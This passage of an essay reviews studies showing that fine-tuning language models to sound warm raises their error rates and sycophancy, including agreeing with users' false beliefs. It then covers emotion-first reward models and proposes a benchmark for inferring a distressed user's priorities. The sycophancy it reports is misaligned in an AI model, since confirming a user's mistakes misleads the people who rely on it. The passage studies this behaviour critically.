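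On average, the warm models' error rate was 7.4 percentage points higher than the originals'. The gap widened to 11.9 points when the question came with a sentence expressing sadness, but anger made no significant difference to it. This suggests that the tenant's grief about the flat is more likely to lead to extra errors than her fury at the landlord. When users stated a false belief, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals'. If the tenant writes that the landlord can't use a private email against her, a warm model may be more likely to agree, and she would then be telling the assistant to send the email based on a mistake it had confirmed.

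Ibrahim and colleagues checked several other explanations. The warm models wrote shorter replies, but adjusting for length left a gap of 7 points. Most of them did as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics. When the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style, the models' error rates stayed about the same or fell.

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, dispute this conclusion. They rebuilt the training data as a larger set of 15,870 conversations. They also trained models on the original replies with no change of tone, a comparison Ibrahim and colleagues had left out. This often did at least as much damage as training on warm replies. Llama-3.1-8B's score on a test of common misconceptions fell from 74% to 65% after either kind of training. Shi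 and colleagues blame the mismatch between long, chatty training conversations and short factual test questions.

That explains part of the loss, but it doesn't easily explain why the cold models, which trained on the same conversations, didn't get worse. The original replies also came from an early version of ChatGPT, whereas GPT-4o rewrote both the warm and the cold ones, so the originals may have been poorer training material.

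Another experiment by Shi and colleagues better separates the effect of tone from the effect of the data. They collected 4,803 examples that matched the tests more closely and had GPT-4o answer them in two ways. One set of answers was warm throughout. In the other, the tone depended on the task: direct for mathematics, firm when a user pressed a false opinion, professional for medicine and warm for emotional support. Training on either set did much less general damage than training on the chatty conversations. But the two sets had different effects on a test of whether a model under pressure contradicts what it otherwise presents as true.

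| Honesty score | Before training | Warm throughout | Tone set by task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50% | 27% | 42% |
| Qwen3-8B | 31% | 22% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 68% | 55% | 62% |

The questions were the same in both columns, so the mismatch in the data can't explain why constant warmth did worse on all three models. Shi and colleagues are right that fine-tuning has drawbacks of its own, and that warmth in the right place needn't reduce accuracy. Their results still count against training a model to be warm all the time. Even the varied tone did little to reduce sycophancy, raising the share of answers in which Llama resisted the user's opinion from 3.7% to only 9.6%.

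Choosing a tone to suit the task is also harder with the tenant's messages than with a test question, because a single message can contain a legal mistake, an order and an expression of despair. The assistant needs to be gentle about the despair and plain about the law in the same reply. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as skilled therapists' replies, though they say it is an open question whether this would preserve both warmth and honesty.

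### Whether to soothe before solving

Some training methods set the order of what a reply should do. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *EmoS*, trained a model to score other models' spoken replies from 1 to 4 for emotional intelligence, intending to use it later as a reward. For conversations with someone angry or panicking, the training data follow an "emotion-first" rule that a reply must soothe the person before offering a practical solution. A reply that deals only with the problem gets a 2.

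EmoS gave exactly the expected score to 83.8% of replies in synthetic speech, but to only 62.9% in real conversations from YouTube. Both figures measure how well it applies the rules, not whether people feel better or do better when a reply follows the rules.

A different part of its training data fits the tenant's case better. In one example, someone says in a sad, heavy voice that they have decided to quit their job. The top-scoring reply accepts the decision, mentions the sadness and offers to help them first prepare what to say to their boss. Advising the person not to decide so quickly scores one point less, and only adding the resignation to their calendar scores lowest. The tenant's assistant acts much like the top-scoring reply when it drafts her email before sending it, but it has to detect her hesitation from her words alone.

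Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *EchoChat*, trained a voice assistant to work out what the person needs before choosing how to respond. It first describes the emotion it hears, then infers the speaker's state of mind and most urgent need, and then picks a strategy. Another model scores each of these steps, and a later step earns credit only if the earlier ones were good enough:

reasoning reward = a₁s₁ + a₂s₂g₁ + a₃s₃g₁g₂

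Here s₁, s₂ and s₃ are the scores for the three steps, the a's are their weights, and each g is 1 if that step's score reached a threshold and 0 if it didn't. Suppose the weights are equal, the threshold is 0.6 and the scores are 0.4, 0.9 and 0.9. The formula gives 0.13, compared with a plain average of 0.73, because the later steps build on a misreading and earn no credit.

The same idea could help with priorities. An assistant might hold the tenant's email because it guessed that she was afraid of the landlord, when her main concern was the flat. Holding the email was right, but the wrong guess would mislead the assistant in the next conversation. A staged reward would give the model no credit for the action until it had correctly identified what mattered most to her.

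EchoChat varies whether it soothes a speaker before making suggestions. When a speaker says she feels she is drowning, it infers that she needs someone to hear her and offers sympathy and a slow breath. When a cheerful speaker asks how to bring two groups of friends together, it goes almost straight to suggestions. But GPT-5.1 wrote the descriptions of what each speaker needed in the training examples. The developers also filtered out anything involving self-harm, so EchoChat's results provide little evidence of how it would respond in a crisis.

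Soothing first has some support from the experiment in which more volunteers moved to safety when a negotiator built a relationship before asking them to move, but it doesn't suit everyone. Larry Boff wanted an ambulance, and kind words before the dispatch would have delayed help for his stepmother. If the tenant had a legal objection due at midnight, helping her finish it would be the most soothing thing an assistant could do at 11:40. On an ordinary night, acknowledging the eviction in half a sentence and starting on the draft may help her more than a paragraph of sympathy.

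### A test of the skill

Test designers would start each case by inventing a person and deciding in advance how that person ranks their wants and how strongly they hold each one. One version of the tenant would put the flat first, another would put getting through the night first, and each of the four wants would come first equally often. A model that assumes every mother would put her home first would then be right only a quarter of the time.

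The simulated user would have written calmly in an earlier conversation and would now write in a panic. A script would make her demand one thing loudly, contradict herself and take back an instruction, and would set how often her answers match her true ranking of what she wants. In some cases the loud demand has to be what she wants most, or a model could pass by ignoring anyone who is upset. In others she should have changed her mind for a good reason, such as learning that her landlord lied, and her new ranking should count as the correct one.

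The assistant could ask at most three questions, with some chance that the user leaves after each one. It would then act, by sending the email, saving a draft or doing something else. The script would then move to Thursday, when the calm user would read what happened, without learning how the landlord reacted, and say whether the assistant did what she would have wanted. Her verdict should be derived from her fixed ordering, because a language model improvising it might approve of the assistant's action just because the transcript is polite.

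#### Measuring the result

After each conversation, the test would ask the model to write down the ordering it had inferred. *Top-choice accuracy* is the share of conversations in which it put the right want first. *Kendall's tau* (τ) compares the whole ordering, pair by pair:

τ = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / all pairs

Kendall's τ runs from 1 for a perfect match to −1 for a complete reversal. Suppose the tenant's true order is flat, night, deposit, anger, where "anger" stands for telling the landlord off. Swapping two adjacent wants gets one of the six pairs wrong, so τ = (5 − 1)/6 ≈ 0.67.

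| Inferred order | τ | Top want | Flat above anger | Deposit above anger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Night, flat, deposit, anger | 0.67 | Wrong | Right | Right |
| Flat, night, anger, deposit | 0.67 | Right | Right | Wrong |
| Flat, anger, deposit, night | 0.00 | Right | Right | Wrong |

A model that swaps the first two wants gets the same τ as one that swaps the last two. Unlike the other model, it gets the top want wrong, but it is the only one that gets both comparisons that bear on the email right. So neither τ nor accuracy on the top want reliably shows whether the assistant would do the right thing with the email.

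That requires the test to measure the *loss from the action taken*, which is how much worse the action's result is than the best available action's result under the person's true ordering. An example can reuse the earlier figures for the email, with a legal objection added.

| Case | Loss if sent tonight | Loss if held |
|---|---|---|
| Furious email, flat comes first | 100 | 0 |
| Furious email, telling him off comes first | 0 | 10 |
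| Objection to the eviction, due at midnight | 0 | 100 |

If the cases are equally common, an assistant that always sends has an average loss of 33, and one that always holds averages 37. But an assistant that ignored the person's priorities and only checked for deadlines would average only 3. The test therefore also needs cases where the right choice depends on which want matters most to the person, and where either mistake causes a large loss. For example, a man may have an hour to book the last flight to see his dying father, but would miss a custody hearing if he went.

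The last measure is how many questions the assistant asked and how many words the person had to read, since a model can pack three questions into one. Adding all these measures into a single score would be a mistake, because an assistant that never asked what "get through the night" meant should fail that conversation, however well it ranked the deposit.

For comparison, researchers could apply the three simple rules to the same cases, choosing the latest, loudest or first-mentioned want. They could also test each model after telling it the true ordering. If it still acted badly, the problem would be in acting on priorities rather than inferring them. With 400 conversations, a top-choice accuracy of 60% would have a margin of error of about 5 points either way, so small differences between models would mean little.

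### How realistic the distress is

Simulated users can sound unlike real people. Clinicians found VERA-MH's users only somewhat realistic, and EmoS scored 21 points lower on real conversations than on synthetic speech. Actors can help make distress sound real. For EchoChat's test, 20 professional actors recorded the users' lines, and the researchers kept a recording only if three reviewers agreed that it conveyed the intended emotion.

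The harder problem is how panic changes what people say about their priorities, and realistic wording wouldn't solve it. A script has to assume how often panicked answers match the true ordering, such as 60% of the time, and nobody has measured this. A model could do well because its usual behavior suits the figure the authors chose. They should therefore run the test with several figures and report whether the ranking of models changes. They should also use different models to play the users in training and in testing, so that a high score can't come from learning what one simulator responds well to.

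People who have been through an eviction, a bereavement or a suicidal crisis could improve the scripts by saying what they asked for at the time, what they left out and what they would have given up. However, knowing how things turned out will have made their memories neater.

### Testing with real people

Testing whether the assistant finds out what people want requires real people, which raises ethical problems. Researchers can't frighten someone with a false eviction notice or randomly assign people in danger to an assistant they expect to be worse. Consent given during a crisis is doubtful, and asking someone to rank their wants for a study takes attention they need for themselves.

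Researchers would do better to recruit people while they are calm. Volunteers could rank some everyday wants, agree to let researchers study their later conversations with an assistant, and choose how they may be contacted. When a volunteer came to the assistant upset about a refund or a quarrel with a neighbour, the assistant would help as usual, and researchers would ask the volunteer about their priorities again a few days later. For comparison, other volunteers would answer at the same intervals without having been upset. Trained staff would need to be on call, since a complaint about a neighbour can turn out to be something more serious. If this went well, researchers could consider studying more severe distress.

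A study like this would also give a first estimate of the missing reliability figure, at least for mild distress. It would require researchers to keep records of people in distress and link them to what those people said before and after. The tenant's conversation also contains details about her daughter and her landlord, neither of whom agreed to take part. Follow-up messages can also do harm. If she had written about a violent partner instead of a landlord, he could see a notification on Thursday asking how she felt about Tuesday night and learn that she had asked for help. Volunteers should therefore be able to delete a conversation after they have calmed down, and follow-up messages shouldn't mention what the conversation was about.
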